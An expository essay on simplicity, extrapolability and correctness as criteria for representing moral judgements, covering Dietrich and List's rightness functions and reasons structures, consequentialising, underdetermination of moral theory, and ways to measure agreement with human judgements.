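# Simplicity, extrapolability and correctness as criteria for representing moral judgements

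## Moral judgements and the ways to represent them

Simplicity, extrapolability and correctness are three criteria for comparing the forms in which a learner can store moral judgements. A verdict is a judgement that a particular option is, or is not, permissible in a particular situation. A child hears verdicts when she is told that she may not take her brother's toy but may borrow the neighbour's ball. A philosopher collects opinions about invented cases, and an engineer who wants a machine to respect moral norms assembles decision problems with their answers. Each has a finite number of verdicts, but there is no limit to the situations that may still arise, and nobody has judged most of them.

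A representation of moral judgements is any finite device that the learner uses to produce verdicts, such as a list, a ranking, a set of principles or a trained neural network (a program whose numerical settings a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples). Correctness is how well the representation's verdicts agree with the judgements it should capture. Simplicity is how briefly the representation can be stated in a given vocabulary. Extrapolability is its capacity to give good verdicts in situations outside the judged sample.

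Moral philosophers already use versions of correctness and simplicity to compare theories. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao describes a project of building moral theories that conform to existing intuitions and also have virtues such as consistency, simplicity and explanatory depth. He argues that the most natural justification for this project presupposes moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts for a theory to get right. The appeal to simplicity is therefore open to dispute. Extrapolability matters for a more practical reason, because the learner will have to act in situations that the sample did not contain.

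### Options, contexts and rightness functions

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) provides a precise vocabulary for the problem. It starts with options, which are the things an agent might choose, such as actions. A context is a situation in which an agent chooses. It determines which options are available and can include any other facts that might bear on the choice, such as the time, the history, the cultural setting or the agent's identity.

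For a context K, write [K] for the set of options available in it. A rightness function R assigns to each context K the set R(K) of options that are permissible there. Only available options can be permissible, so

R(K) ⊆ [K].

If every available option is permissible, R(K) is the whole of [K]. If only one option is permissible, R(K) has a single member. R(K) can also be empty, in which case every available option is wrong and the agent faces a moral dilemma. Economists use almost the same mathematical object, called a choice function, to describe what people actually choose. Dietrich and List reinterpret it as describing what people are morally permitted to choose, and they drop the usual requirement that the chosen set be non-empty.

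Under utilitarianism, for example, the rightness function R assigns to each context K exactly the available options that produce the greatest total welfare. A rightness function expresses what Dietrich and List call the deontic content of a moral theory, which is all the permissibility verdicts that the theory implies across all contexts, without its reasons for them.

Two theories can therefore differ and still share a rightness function. Dietrich and List cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that his preferred versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism make essentially the same recommendations. If he was right, a learner who knew all their verdicts would still not know which theory explained them. Permissibility also does not distinguish merely acceptable acts from heroic ones. Dietrich and List set this complication aside, but they note that a further function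 could pick out the heroic options within R(K).

They recommend putting facts about the situation in the description of the context and not in the descriptions of the options, so that the same option can occur in more than one context. This matters a good deal for learning, because a learner that describes every option so fully that it can never recur cannot ask whether an option that is permissible in K would still be permissible in a different context K′.

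### Two ways to store the verdicts about a cake

Dietrich and List take a small example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest may choose from a big piece of cake (x), a medium piece (y) and a small piece (z). Taking the biggest would be greedy, so politeness permits the medium and the small. Now suppose the big piece has gone. The medium piece is the biggest one left, and politeness permits only the small. If the available pieces are all that matters about the context, the two judgements are

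R({x, y, z}) = {y, z} and R({y, z}) = {z}.

The most straightforward representation is a list containing these two lines. It is perfectly correct, but it gives no judgement when the host comes back with only the big piece and the small one. The guest could add a line for each new menu, but the list would soon become unmanageable. Ten pieces of cake allow 1,023 different menus, since each piece is either offered or not and at least one must be. If ten further yes-or-no facts about the occasion might also matter (such as whether the guest is a child or whether the host has already eaten), the number of contexts exceeds one million.

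A ranking is far more economical. Let a ≽ b mean that a ranks at least as high as b. A ranking represents a rightness function if, in every context, the permissible options are the ones that rank at least as high as everything available:

R(K) = {a ∈ [K] : a ≽ b for all b ∈ [K]}.

A ranking of ten pieces gives a verdict for all 1,023 menus, but no ranking gives the polite guest's verdicts. In the first context, the medium and small pieces are both permissible, so they must tie. But in the second context, only the small piece is permissible, so it must rank strictly higher than the medium one.

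No ranking can represent the polite guest's judgements, however we define a ranking. If y is permissible when all three pieces are available, y must rank at least as high as x, y and z. Without x, y still ranks at least as high as everything that remains, so it must still be permissible. Under any rightness function that a ranking represents, a permissible option stays permissible when other options are removed, but the polite guest judges y impermissible once x is gone.

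The same thing happens outside table manners, in a moral theory that Dietrich and List discuss for other purposes. According to satisficing utilitarianism, an option is permissible if its total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. Suppose three options have welfare 100, 80 and 64. Both options are permissible in a choice between 100 and 80 or between 80 and 64, but only the 100 is permissible in a choice between 100 and 64. An ordinary ranking would have to put 100 level with 80 and 80 level with 64, yet place 100 above 64. One can keep the representation by giving up transitivity (the principle that if a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a ranks at least as high as c), but then "ranks higher" can no longer mean "is better" for anyone who thinks that betterness is transitive.

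Defenders of rankings can remove the contradiction by redescribing the options, so that "the medium piece when a bigger one is there" and "the medium piece when it is the biggest" count as different options. Dietrich and List answer that if each option includes its whole context, a ranking can represent any rightness function, and it does so by listing the verdicts in another notation. That seems right, and it means that the redescribed ranking, like the list, doesn't carry over to new contexts, because an option tied to one context doesn't occur in any other. A lighter redescription, which records only whether a piece is the biggest on offer, does carry over to new menus. But then that property determines the verdicts, and the order of the pieces contributes nothing.

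This suggests storing a rule about that property: do not take the biggest piece on offer. The rule is short, fits both judgements, and applies to menus that nobody has considered, but other rules do too. For example, if the pieces weigh 300, 200 and 100 grams, a rule against taking a piece heavier than the average of those on offer also forbids only the 300-gram piece.

| Pieces on offer (grams) | Two-line list | Not the biggest | No heavier than average |
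|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 200, 100 (judged) | 200, 100 | 200, 100 | 200, 100 |
| 200, 100 (judged) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 300, 100 | no verdict | 100 | 100 |
| 400, 300, 200, 100 | no verdict | 300, 200, 100 | 200, 100 |
| 100 | no verdict | nothing is permissible | 100 |

The two rules are equally correct on the sample and about equally simple. They give different verdicts on the 300-gram piece on the longer menu, and again when only one piece of cake is left. In the second case, the rule against taking the biggest piece yields a moral dilemma, which few people would consider good manners. The definition of extrapolability therefore requires good verdicts, not just verdicts, because a rule can cover every case and still be wrong in the cases that nobody checked.

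### What it means to learn morality

So far "learning" has meant little more than fitting a sample and extrapolating from it. In *Moral Learning*, however, the philosopher Peter Railton (2017) points out that "learning" is a success term. Someone who has learned something has got it right in some respect, whereas a person can absorb or copy a mistake. An account of moral learning therefore needs a standard of success, and it may seem that we must settle which moral theory is true before we can say that anyone has learned any morality.

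Railton avoids this problem by using six standards that rival moral theories share. Moral thinking aims to be impartial, general, consistent and independent of appeals to special authority, and it is supposed to guide thought and action. He argues that these five standards also apply to science. The sixth, which sets morality apart, is a direct concern with the harm or benefit of those whom an action might affect. Researchers can then study how people come to think in ways that have these features, and to treat the features as important, without siding with Kant or the utilitarians. Accepting the list involves fewer commitments than accepting a moral theory, but the list is not neutral about everything, since it excludes a code of honour that gives no weight to harm.

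Railton's standard and the criterion of correctness can give different results. If a teacher always favours his own family and a pupil learns to reproduce all of his verdicts, the pupil is perfectly correct relative to those verdicts. On Railton's account, however, the pupil has to that extent learned the teacher's habits rather than morality, because the verdicts are not impartial. Correctness is always relative to some body of judgements, and somebody has to choose which judgements to use, perhaps through reflective equilibrium, in which principles and particular judgements are adjusted to one another until they fit.

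Railton also explains how such learning could work. In his view, people acquire moral understanding through the same general-purpose processes they use to learn about causes, places and other minds, with no need for an inborn moral faculty. He takes from David Hume the puzzle of how people get from particular, fleeting experiences to general beliefs about causes and about right and wrong, which reach well past anything they have observed. Inborn rules would not solve this puzzle, because the learner would need a further rule for applying each rule, and so on without end. Hume's solution was that the mind projects patterns from past experience onto new cases by default, and strengthens or weakens its expectations as they succeed or fail.

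Railton cites work on rats in mazes as modern evidence that learners build more than a record of the past. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, the cells that encode its position become active again, in sequences that trace routes through the maze. In a 2010 study by Gupta and colleagues, some of those sequences traced short cuts that the rat had never taken. A new route could come from a map but not from a list of past journeys. This evidence is hard to extend to moral judgement, however. A rat that tries a short cut soon finds out whether it leads to the food, but it is less obvious how a person finds out that a new moral verdict was mistaken. Railton's Humean answer is sympathy, which lets people simulate what an action is like for those it affects. Sympathy would provide feedback about harm, but it would help less with a promise to someone who has since died.

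Railton also grants that every learning system depends on something unlearned, such as default dispositions or prior expectations. For example, the two cake rules fit the sample equally well, so a learner who settles on one has relied on something besides the sample.

### Where the question came from

The debate over how to represent moral judgements began in moral philosophy. Philosophers such as Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore have suggested that every plausible moral theory can take a consequentialist form, in which the right options are those ranked highest in some ranking, if "consequence" is defined broadly enough. Campbell Brown replied that there are formal limits to this. Dietrich and List agreed with Brown and looked for a format that would also cover the theories beyond those limits.

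Engineers had their own reasons to want such a format. In May 2016, List and three computer scientists and roboticists, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Alan Winfield, held a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. According to the official record, *Engineering Moral Agents* (Fisher, List et al., 2016), the organisers wanted to bring moral philosophers together with artificial intelligence researchers, and the questions included how to formalise and verify a machine's ethics. List presented the rightness function there, along with the format he and Dietrich had devised.

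A shorter account of the same meeting, *Engineering Moral Machines* by Fisher, List and colleagues, contrasts two ways to make a machine behave morally: constraining its actions with written norms, or training it on examples of moral decision problems paired with target judgements. Written norms make it possible in principle to prove that the machine's reasoning works as intended, but common-sense morality is vague in places, its principles conflict, and nobody has formalised it completely. Training doesn't require a finished theory, but it does require a large and convincing set of examples, and even moral philosophers disagree about the right answers. The trained machine may also be unable to explain its choices. The participants also raised the open question of whether a machine has to get only its actions right, in which case deontic content is enough, or the reasons for them as well.

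Dietrich and List returned to this in November 2017, in a talk at a meeting on autonomous systems at Cumberland Lodge in England. The talk, *What matters and how it matters* (2017), had almost the same title as their paper. Early on, they asked why we shouldn't simply tell the robot the rightness function and let it carry that out, and they closed with a part on learning to be moral, for humans or robots.

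In one sense nobody could give the robot the complete function, because the people instructing it have judged only a sample of contexts and do not have the complete function themselves. Even if they did, the arithmetic of the cake menus suggests that they could not write it out line by line. They would have to give the robot something shorter from which it could work out the verdicts, and a ranking of the options will not work if the morality resembles the polite guest's. Dietrich and List propose a reasons structure, which specifies the properties that matter in each context and which sets of those properties outweigh which others.

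## Representing judgements by the reasons behind them

Reasons structures and rankings both yield verdicts by a fixed rule, but a reasons structure can also reflect how a piece of cake compares with the rest of the menu, which a ranking of the pieces cannot. It can therefore represent the polite guest's judgements.

### Three types of property

Dietrich and List attach properties to option-context pairs, written ⟨x, K⟩, where x is an option and K is a context. We usually talk as if a property belonged to the option alone, as when we call a dish vegetarian or a piece of cake big. Attaching properties to pairs gives three types of property.

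Whether a pair has an *option property* depends only on the option. For example, a vegetarian dish is vegetarian on every menu. Whether it has a *context property* depends only on the context, so all the options in a context share it. An example is whether the menu offers at least two dishes. Whether it has a *relational property* depends on both the option and the context. The same dish can be the most calorific on one menu but not on another. A context can include the identity of the person choosing, so relational properties can depend on that too. An example is whether an act would be a killing by the chooser.

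Admissible properties are those a representation is allowed to mention. P(x, K) is the set of all admissible properties, of any type, that option x has in context K.

### Relevance, weighing and the rule for permissibility

A reasons structure is a pair ⟨N, ⊵⟩. The normative relevance function N assigns to each context K the set N(K) of admissible properties that matter morally in K. The weighing relation ⊵ compares sets of properties. S ⊵ S′ means that S weighs at least as much as S′, and S ▷ S′ means that S outweighs S′.

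Dietrich and List place one constraint on N:

N(K) = N(K′) whenever K and K′ have the same context properties.

Anyone who thinks that different things matter in two situations must therefore be able to point to an admissible difference between the situations. The weighing relation, by contrast, is the same in every context. In its simplest form, each property has a numerical weight and the weights add up, but a property may also count in favour of an act in one combination of properties and against it in another.

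To find out which options are permissible in K, take each option's admissible properties and keep only those that matter in K:

N(x, K) = P(x, K) ∩ N(K).

An option is permissible if its remaining set weighs at least as much as the set of every available option:

R(K) = {x ∈ [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for all y ∈ [K]}.

This is the rule for rankings, except that the ranking applies to sets of properties. An option can have different sets in different contexts.

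In the cake example, let "polite" be the relational property of not being the biggest piece on offer. Suppose that in every context only politeness matters, and that {polite} ▷ ∅, where ∅ is the empty set. When all three pieces are available, the medium and small pieces have {polite} and the big piece has ∅, so the medium and small pieces are permissible. Once the big piece is gone, the medium piece has ∅ and only the small piece is permissible, even though the weighing hasn't changed.

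The earlier rule against taking the biggest piece also forbade taking the last piece on the plate. A reasons structure can avoid this. The last piece's set of relevant properties is ∅, so taking it is permissible if ∅ weighs at least as much as itself, as one would expect. To make an act wrong even when it is the only option, as murder is on a theory Dietrich and List discuss, we have to give up that assumption for the act's properties. The set of properties that makes an act murder must not weigh at least as much as itself. This sounds odd if "weighs" means "is as good as", but it is harmless if ⊵ only represents which sets defeat which.

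Gaps in the weighing relation also affect the verdicts. Suppose one option is honest, another is kind, and the weighing relation does not compare honesty with kindness. Under the rule above, neither option is permissible. Dietrich and List also consider a rule on which an option is permissible unless some alternative strictly outweighs it. Under that rule, both options are permissible. The second rule seems better for a theory on which the two values really are incomparable. But if the gap exists only because a learner has never met a case that pits honesty against kindness, neither verdict has any support, and withholding judgement would be safer.

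### A basket of sweets

The cake needed only one property. In their 2017 talk, Dietrich and List give an example with one of each type, in which someone chooses from a basket of sweets:

- *healthy* is the option property of being a healthy sweet;
- *vulgar* is the context property that the basket contains a Mars or a Snickers;
- *polite* is the relational property of not being the only healthy sweet on offer.

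In a basket that is not vulgar, both politeness and health matter, and politeness has priority. In a vulgar basket, politeness no longer matters. In symbols,

N(K) = {polite, healthy} if K is not vulgar, and N(K) = {healthy} if K is vulgar;

{polite, healthy} ▷ {polite} ▷ {healthy} ▷ ∅.

Suppose that dark chocolate is healthy and that white chocolate and Mars bars are not. In the first case, the basket contains one dark chocolate and one white. Taking the dark chocolate is not polite, because it is the only healthy sweet, but taking the white one is. Since {polite} outweighs {healthy}, only the white chocolate is permissible.

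Now someone adds a Mars. The basket is vulgar, so only health matters. The dark chocolate still has {healthy}, while the white chocolate and the Mars have ∅, so only the dark chocolate is permissible.

| Basket | What matters | Dark | White | Mars | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark, white | politeness and health | {healthy} | {polite} | not on offer | white |
| dark, white, Mars | health | {healthy} | ∅ | ∅ | dark |

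Adding the Mars reverses the verdict on the other two sweets, although the Mars itself is not permissible. No ranking of the sweets could give this result, because under any ranking the dark chocolate would stay permissible if the Mars were removed.

The same structure gives verdicts on baskets that the example did not mention. If the host adds a second healthy sweet instead of the Mars, neither healthy sweet is the only one. Both now have {polite, healthy}, so both are permissible and the white chocolate is not. *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) uses the same approach to explain what people actually choose. The paper lists as one advantage that properties can recombine in new ways, which helps to predict choices in contexts nobody has observed.

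Dietrich and List adapt a more serious example of a relational property's effects from the work of Larry Temkin and Alex Voorhoeve. Suppose we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one, with total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively. In a choice between the first two options, we should save the 10,000, and between the last two, the billions. But between the first and the last, we should cure the young person, since it would be disrespectful to let someone die to spare others a very slight impairment.

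These three verdicts form a cycle, and Temkin takes such cases as evidence that "better than" is not transitive. Dietrich and List add a relational property, "disrespectful", which saving the billions has only when curing the dying person is also possible. Any option without this property outweighs any option with it, and otherwise more welfare is better. This weighing relation is transitive and gives all three verdicts. It also settles the choice among all three options, which the pairwise verdicts alone do not. Saving the billions is disrespectful in that choice and ranks last, and saving the 10,000 is better than curing one, so we should save the 10,000.

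### Which judgements have a reasons structure?

Dietrich and List prove that a reasons structure can represent a rightness function if and only if the function satisfies an axiom about options' profiles. An option's profile in a context is the set of all the admissible properties it has there. Suppose that an option x is available in a context K and that, for every option y available in K, there is some context in which an option with x's profile is permissible while an option with y's profile is available. Under the axiom, x must then be permissible in K.

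The axiom is necessary because it follows from the rule and the constraint on N. A profile includes context properties, so any context in which x's profile occurs has the same context properties as K. By the constraint on N, the same properties matter there. If an option with x's profile was permissible there alongside one with y's profile, then x's relevant properties weigh at least as much as y's. When this is true for every y, the rule makes x permissible.

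The axiom is also sufficient, because we can build a reasons structure directly from the verdicts. Let every admissible property matter in every context, and let S ⊵ S′ whenever an option with profile S is permissible in some context where an option with profile S′ is available. Every option permissible under the original verdicts is then permissible under the rule, and the axiom ensures that no others are.

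Suppose the only admissible properties of the pieces of cake are their sizes. The medium piece is permissible when all three are available, so its profile is permissible in the presence of the small piece's profile. The axiom then requires the medium piece to be permissible when only those two are available. The guest judges it impermissible, so no reasons structure that mentions only sizes can represent her verdicts. If "polite" is also admissible, the medium piece has different profiles on the two menus and the conflict disappears. The theorem also applies to a finite sample if the judged contexts are treated as the only contexts, so a learner could use a violation of the axiom as a sign that it is considering too few properties.

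However, a learner can always remove a violation by admitting more properties. The property "being option x in context K", for example, belongs to only one option in only one context. If all properties of this form are admissible, no profile occurs in two contexts, so the axiom cannot fail. We can then let {being x in K} weigh at least as much as {being y in K} whenever x is permissible in K and y is available. This represents any rightness function, even one produced by tossing coins. Dietrich and List call such a representation gerrymandered, meaning that the properties were contrived to fit the verdicts. Like a ranking of options that each include their whole context, it only restates the verdicts and gives none for a new context.

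A short word can trivialise a reasons structure, just as a long, contrived description can. If "permissible" is an admissible property, any rightness function has a structure in which only that property matters. This structure is very brief, but nobody can use it without already knowing which options are permissible. "Polite" raises a milder version of this worry. It means not being the biggest piece for the cake and not being the only healthy one for the sweets, so a learner can store the word without storing either condition.

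Dietrich and List conclude that we must commit, at least provisionally, to a view about which properties are admissible before we can usefully ask whether some judgements have a reasons structure. They suggest that the properties might have to be natural, simple or salient to human beings, but they do not say how to measure naturalness, simplicity or salience. The choice of properties matters because two learners with the same sample and method may extrapolate differently if one has a richer vocabulary of properties.

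### Two kinds of underdetermination

Even when the vocabulary is fixed, more than one representation may fit the judgements. Two such representations may disagree about cases that have not been judged, or they may agree on every possible case and differ only in the reasons they give.

A learner that has seen only the two baskets in the table and their verdicts might conclude that politeness stops mattering when the basket is vulgar, or equally that it stops mattering when the basket contains at least three sweets. Both structures fit the sample, but they can give different verdicts on other baskets. If an Austrian Mozart ball, stipulated to be unhealthy, replaces the Mars, then politeness still matters on the first structure, so the white chocolate and the Mozart ball are permissible. On the second structure, only the dark chocolate is permissible.

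A single verdict on the new basket would rule out at least one of these structures. The learner can therefore use correctness to settle such disagreements as the sample grows, but until then needs another basis for choosing. Simplicity is one candidate, but it helps little here because each structure uses one context property. The learner wants extrapolability, but only further judgements would show which structure has it.

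No additional verdict can distinguish between representations that agree on every possible case. Dietrich and List call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content, and compare it to W. V. Quine's claim that different scientific theories can fit all the same observations. One of their examples is ethical egoism, the view that each agent should pursue his or her own interests. We can represent egoism in two ways that give the same verdicts. In one, what matters varies with the context, so Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing and Bob's matters when Bob is choosing. In the other, the same thing matters in every context, namely the welfare of whoever is choosing.

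This is an instance of a general result. If a rightness function has any reasons structure at all, it has one in which the same properties matter in every context, without any addition to the admissible properties. The construction used above for the theorem shows why, since it makes every admissible property matter everywhere. For the sweets, we can let vulgarity matter alongside politeness and health, and set

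{polite} ▷ {healthy}, but {healthy, vulgar} ▷ {polite, vulgar}.

The drawback is that context properties now appear among the reasons. In the original structure, the Mars determined what counted as a reason for choosing a sweet, whereas in the new one vulgarity is one of the things to be weighed. People who care about moral explanation may well think that only one of these structures is right, even though no choice of sweet can show which.

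We can use simplicity to choose between such representations, which give the same verdicts on both known and new cases. The second version of egoism needs one clause for everybody, while the first needs a clause for each person if the learner stores it person by person. Extrapolability doesn't distinguish them, and neither does correctness if it only means agreement with verdicts. But we could widen correctness to cover judgements about reasons. Adults who tell a child not to take the biggest piece often add that it would be greedy, and a learner could try to match that reason too.

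Which cases count as "every possible case" also depends on the set of contexts we started with. If Ann and Bob are the only agents in that set, the two versions of egoism always agree. If we then add Carla, a learner that stored one clause for Ann and one for Bob has no verdict for her, but a learner that stored "the welfare of whoever is choosing" has one. Two representations can therefore be equivalent on one set of contexts and differ in extrapolability when the set grows.

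### Consequentialising

Some philosophers consequentialise moral theories, which means constructing consequentialist counterparts that give the same verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with the view that acts are right when they accord with God's will and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. The counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above outcomes in which she breaks one, and it permits the acts with the highest-ranked outcomes. Lying is still wrong under the counterpart, but because it leads to a lower-ranked outcome rather than because it goes against God's will.

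Jamie Dreier described the basic method in 1993. It takes whatever features of an act are relevant under the original theory and includes them in the consequences. Baumann divides the procedure into two steps in *Going Algorithmic*. The first is to understand consequences broadly. If I lie, one consequence is that I have told a lie, even if nothing else happens as a result.

The second move is necessary because many people think that Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises are worse than one, so on an ordinary ranking of outcomes Abe should break his. Making Abe's promise more valuable than the others does not help, because then Bert should break his own promise to protect Abe's. Consequentialisers therefore give each agent a separate ranking, so that the outcome in which an agent keeps his own promise is better relative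 to that agent.

A more mechanical method, the Footian Procedure, ranks the outcomes of the acts that the original theory permits above the outcomes of the acts that it forbids in each choice. Whenever such a ranking exists, it reproduces the theory's verdicts. But the procedure needs all the verdicts as input, so it cannot help a learner that has only a sample of them infer the rest.

The procedure can also fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which act A is morally better than B, B than C, and C than A, which no transitive ranking of outcomes can reproduce. Campbell Brown adds that consequentialism cannot represent situations in which every available act is wrong, because it must always permit an act whose outcome no other outranks. Dietrich and List define consequentialism as the view that only option properties matter, and on that definition the polite guest's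 morality is not consequentialist. Allowing properties that depend on who is choosing, as Dreier and Portmore do, would cover Abe's promise but not the cake, because the relevant property in the cake case depends on the menu. Paul Hurley goes further and argues that the procedure fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics.

Other theories can also be adjusted to match a rival's verdicts. To "Kantianise" utilitarianism, one keeps the principle that right acts show proper respect for humanity and adds that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises happiness. This works only when the principle is vague enough. Baumann points out that a theory on which acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people could never match utilitarianism, which would sometimes require one of the chosen to suffer for the sake of outsiders. The vagueness that makes the matching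 possible also means that a learner cannot derive verdicts from "respect for humanity" until someone specifies what respect requires.

Benjamin Sachs suggests an even more direct way to turn a consequentialist theory into one based on duties, which is to write down a command for every case, such as "don't kill Jones". Shelly Kagan, discussing a similar procedure, called the result a shopping list. Baumann agrees that such a list hardly looks like a moral theory, and he tries to shorten it by replacing groups of commands with general principles. For example, a ban on torture for its own sake can replace many particular commands. But a general ban on lying would not work, because a consequentialist theory will require some lies and forbid others. For such cases Baumann suggests two tools from the history of duty-based ethics. One is the doctrine of double effect, on which an act that would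 be wrong if the agent intended the harm can be right if she merely foresees it. The other is W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which brings back the problem of weighing because these duties can outweigh one another.

### How much hangs on the reasons?

Dreier concludes that two theories that must agree about every act are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. On this view, the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is empty if every plausible theory has a consequentialist equivalent. Dietrich and List compare this to instrumentalism about science, the view that theories are tools for accommodating observations and that little is at stake between theories that accommodate the same ones.

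On one view, anyone who attaches significance to moral reasons ought to disagree with Dreier, because an accurate representation of a moral theory should capture its reasons as well as its verdicts. This seems right. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves everything we might want to say about it, but "lying is wrong because God forbids it" and "lying is wrong because of its outcome" are competing explanations. A person who stops believing in God has a reason to revise the first but not the second. But Dreier's position is more attractive for a learner whose only task is to act rightly, because if its verdicts are right in every context, it will do nothing wrong, whichever reasons it has stored.

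The form in which moral judgements are represented can matter even when the judgements are the same. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder (2017) considers the question of whether we should consequentialise a theory more important than whether we can. One reason to do so is practical. Seth Lazar consequentialises a non-consequentialist theory that gives verdicts for agents who know all the facts, so that he can use decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, to work out what the theory requires of agents who don't. The two versions agree wherever the agent has full information, but the consequentialised one is easier to extend beyond those cases.

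The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, asks whether the properties in the framework are reasons. He discusses the version that explains a person's preferences and regards it as a form of multi-attribute utility theory, which evaluates alternatives by their combinations of attributes. Dietrich and List's addition is that the relevant attributes can vary between situations. Schwarz accepts the model but thinks this addition is unnecessary for choices that depend on the menu. The result about context-invariant counterparts supports him here.

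Schwarz's main objection concerns what makes a property matter. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee happens to come in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup matters predicts your choice perfectly, even though the colour is not your reason. Schwarz finds no informative account in Dietrich and List of what would rule this model out. They could stipulate that a property matters only if it is a reason for the preference, but then they could not explain reasons in terms of the properties that matter.

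The difficulty is less serious if someone can swap the cups. You would still choose the coffee, which would show that the colour model was wrong, so the taste and colour models would disagree only about a case that nobody had yet observed. But if coffee came in red cups in every possible context, no choice could distinguish taste from colour. A learner that is given only verdicts cannot tell which of two inseparable properties is the reason without help from a restriction on the admissible properties or from people who state their reasons.

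Stated reasons are often of a different type from the ones in a reasons structure, as Schwarz shows with another example. If someone asks why you are carrying an umbrella, you will probably say that it is raining. The rain is a reason because it makes the umbrella a means to being warm and dry, which is what you ultimately care about. Dietrich and List's framework represents what ultimately matters, such as being dry, and leaves out the facts that connect an option to it. Similarly, a host who asks a guest to leave the dark chocolate might explain that another guest can't eat the white one. A learner with a complete reasons structure would still need such facts to tell which options have the properties that matter.

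## Correctness: which judgements to match, and how closely

In the cake and sweets examples, the verdicts were fixed and the only task was to find a representation that reproduced them. Real people change their minds, contradict one another and sometimes admit they were wrong. Anyone who calls a representation correct therefore has to say which judgements it should match and how to count mismatches.

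### Actual judgements, reflective judgements and moral truth

Suppose a hospital wants to store judgements about when a doctor may withhold a diagnosis from a patient. The representation could match the judgements the hospital's doctors actually make. It could match the judgements they would make on reflection, after hearing objections and learning facts they had overlooked. Or it could match the truth about when withholding is permissible, whatever the doctors think. If the doctors withhold bad news out of habit but would stop after talking to their patients, a representation that reproduces the habit matches their actual judgements but not the ones they would make on reflection.

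Researchers can find out people's actual judgements by asking. They can only partly find out people's reflective judgements, because they can give people more time and more arguments but never every relevant argument. Nobody can check a verdict against the moral truth without relying on further moral judgements.

Moral realists think that a reflective judgement can always be false. The members of a slave-owning society might reflect as carefully as they could, still approve of slavery, and be wrong. Realists therefore treat reflective judgements as evidence of moral truth, and they need some reason to think that reflection leads towards it. Some anti-realists hold that what is right is what people would approve of after ideal reflection, so they have to say that the slave owners had not reflected well enough. Others think that moral judgements express attitudes, but they can still say "I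 might be wrong", meaning that their attitudes might improve in ways they would endorse. Error theorists believe that no act is ever really right or wrong, so on their view there are no such truths to match.

A representation can also give the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. Dietrich and List quote Douglas Portmore's remark that moral theories are "in the business of specifying what makes acts right". Suppose patients might sue in exactly the cases where withholding a diagnosis wrongs them. A learner that forbids withholding whenever the patient might sue then gives the right verdict in every case, but on Portmore's view it is still mistaken about what makes withholding wrong. If we widen correctness to cover reasons, we again have to choose between the reasons people give now and those they would give on reflection.

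### Measuring the mismatch

The simplest measure is the error rate. Let vᵢ be 1 if people judge the i-th act in a sample permissible and 0 if they judge it impermissible, and let rᵢ be the representation's verdict on the same act. For n verdicts,

error rate = (1/n) Σ |vᵢ − rᵢ|.

This treats a hesitant judgement like a firm one. To weight judgements by confidence, give each a weight wᵢ and use

weighted error = Σ wᵢ|vᵢ − rᵢ| / Σ wᵢ.

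Weighting verdicts by confidence can change which representation looks better. Suppose that people are confident about five of ten verdicts (weight 1) and hesitant about the other five (weight 0.2). One representation gets a single confident verdict wrong, and a rival gets two hesitant verdicts wrong. The first has a lower error rate (10% against 20%) but a higher weighted error (1/6, or about 17%, against 0.4/6, or about 7%). Confidence is a good weight only if confident judgements tend to be better, which may not be true of dogmatic people's judgements.

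Mistakes can also differ in cost. Let c₁ be the cost of permitting an act that is in fact impermissible, and c₂ the cost of forbidding one that is in fact permissible. If a learner thinks an act is permissible with probability p, permitting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c₁ and forbidding it has an expected cost of pc₂. Permitting is cheaper when

p > c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

If wrongly permitting an act is nine times as bad as wrongly forbidding one, the learner should permit only acts to which it gives a more than 90% chance of being permissible. That threshold may suit surgery, but it would be too strict for everyday social situations. Deciding how bad each error is requires a moral judgement.

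Many moral judgements come in degrees, which can be compared in several ways. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), and again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, but only 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, and another 11% moved onto or off it. One could therefore report that about half of the judgements were unstable, or that about one in seven was. A correlation can also miss a change altogether, since it would have been perfect if every rating had risen by one point.

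These reversals also limit how correct a representation can be. If a person reverses her verdict, a representation that stores one fixed verdict for her must be wrong about one of the two sessions. With reversals in 14% of cases, its error rate over both sessions is at least 7%.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third session to find out whether people had good reasons for changing their minds. Those who had changed a judgement between the first two sessions were more likely to change again, which one would not expect if they had found a lasting reason. Participants who said that thinking or discussion had changed their minds accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Some of the other changes may be measurement error, since people can be careless when answering online surveys.

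### The argument that moral judgements are too unreliable

Some philosophers doubt that we should try to match ordinary moral judgements at all. Peter Singer has argued that many of these judgements are products of our evolutionary and cultural history, and that conflicting with them doesn't count against a moral theory. *Revisionary intuitionism* (Huemer, 2008) discusses four challenges to moral intuitions: that they conflict with each other, and that culture, biological instincts, and personal interests and emotions unduly influence them. A later online summary, also called *Revisionary Intuitionism*, illustrates the challenge from biological instincts with the duty to feed one's children. Parents who feel this duty pass on more copies of their genes, which explains the feeling whether or not the duty exists.

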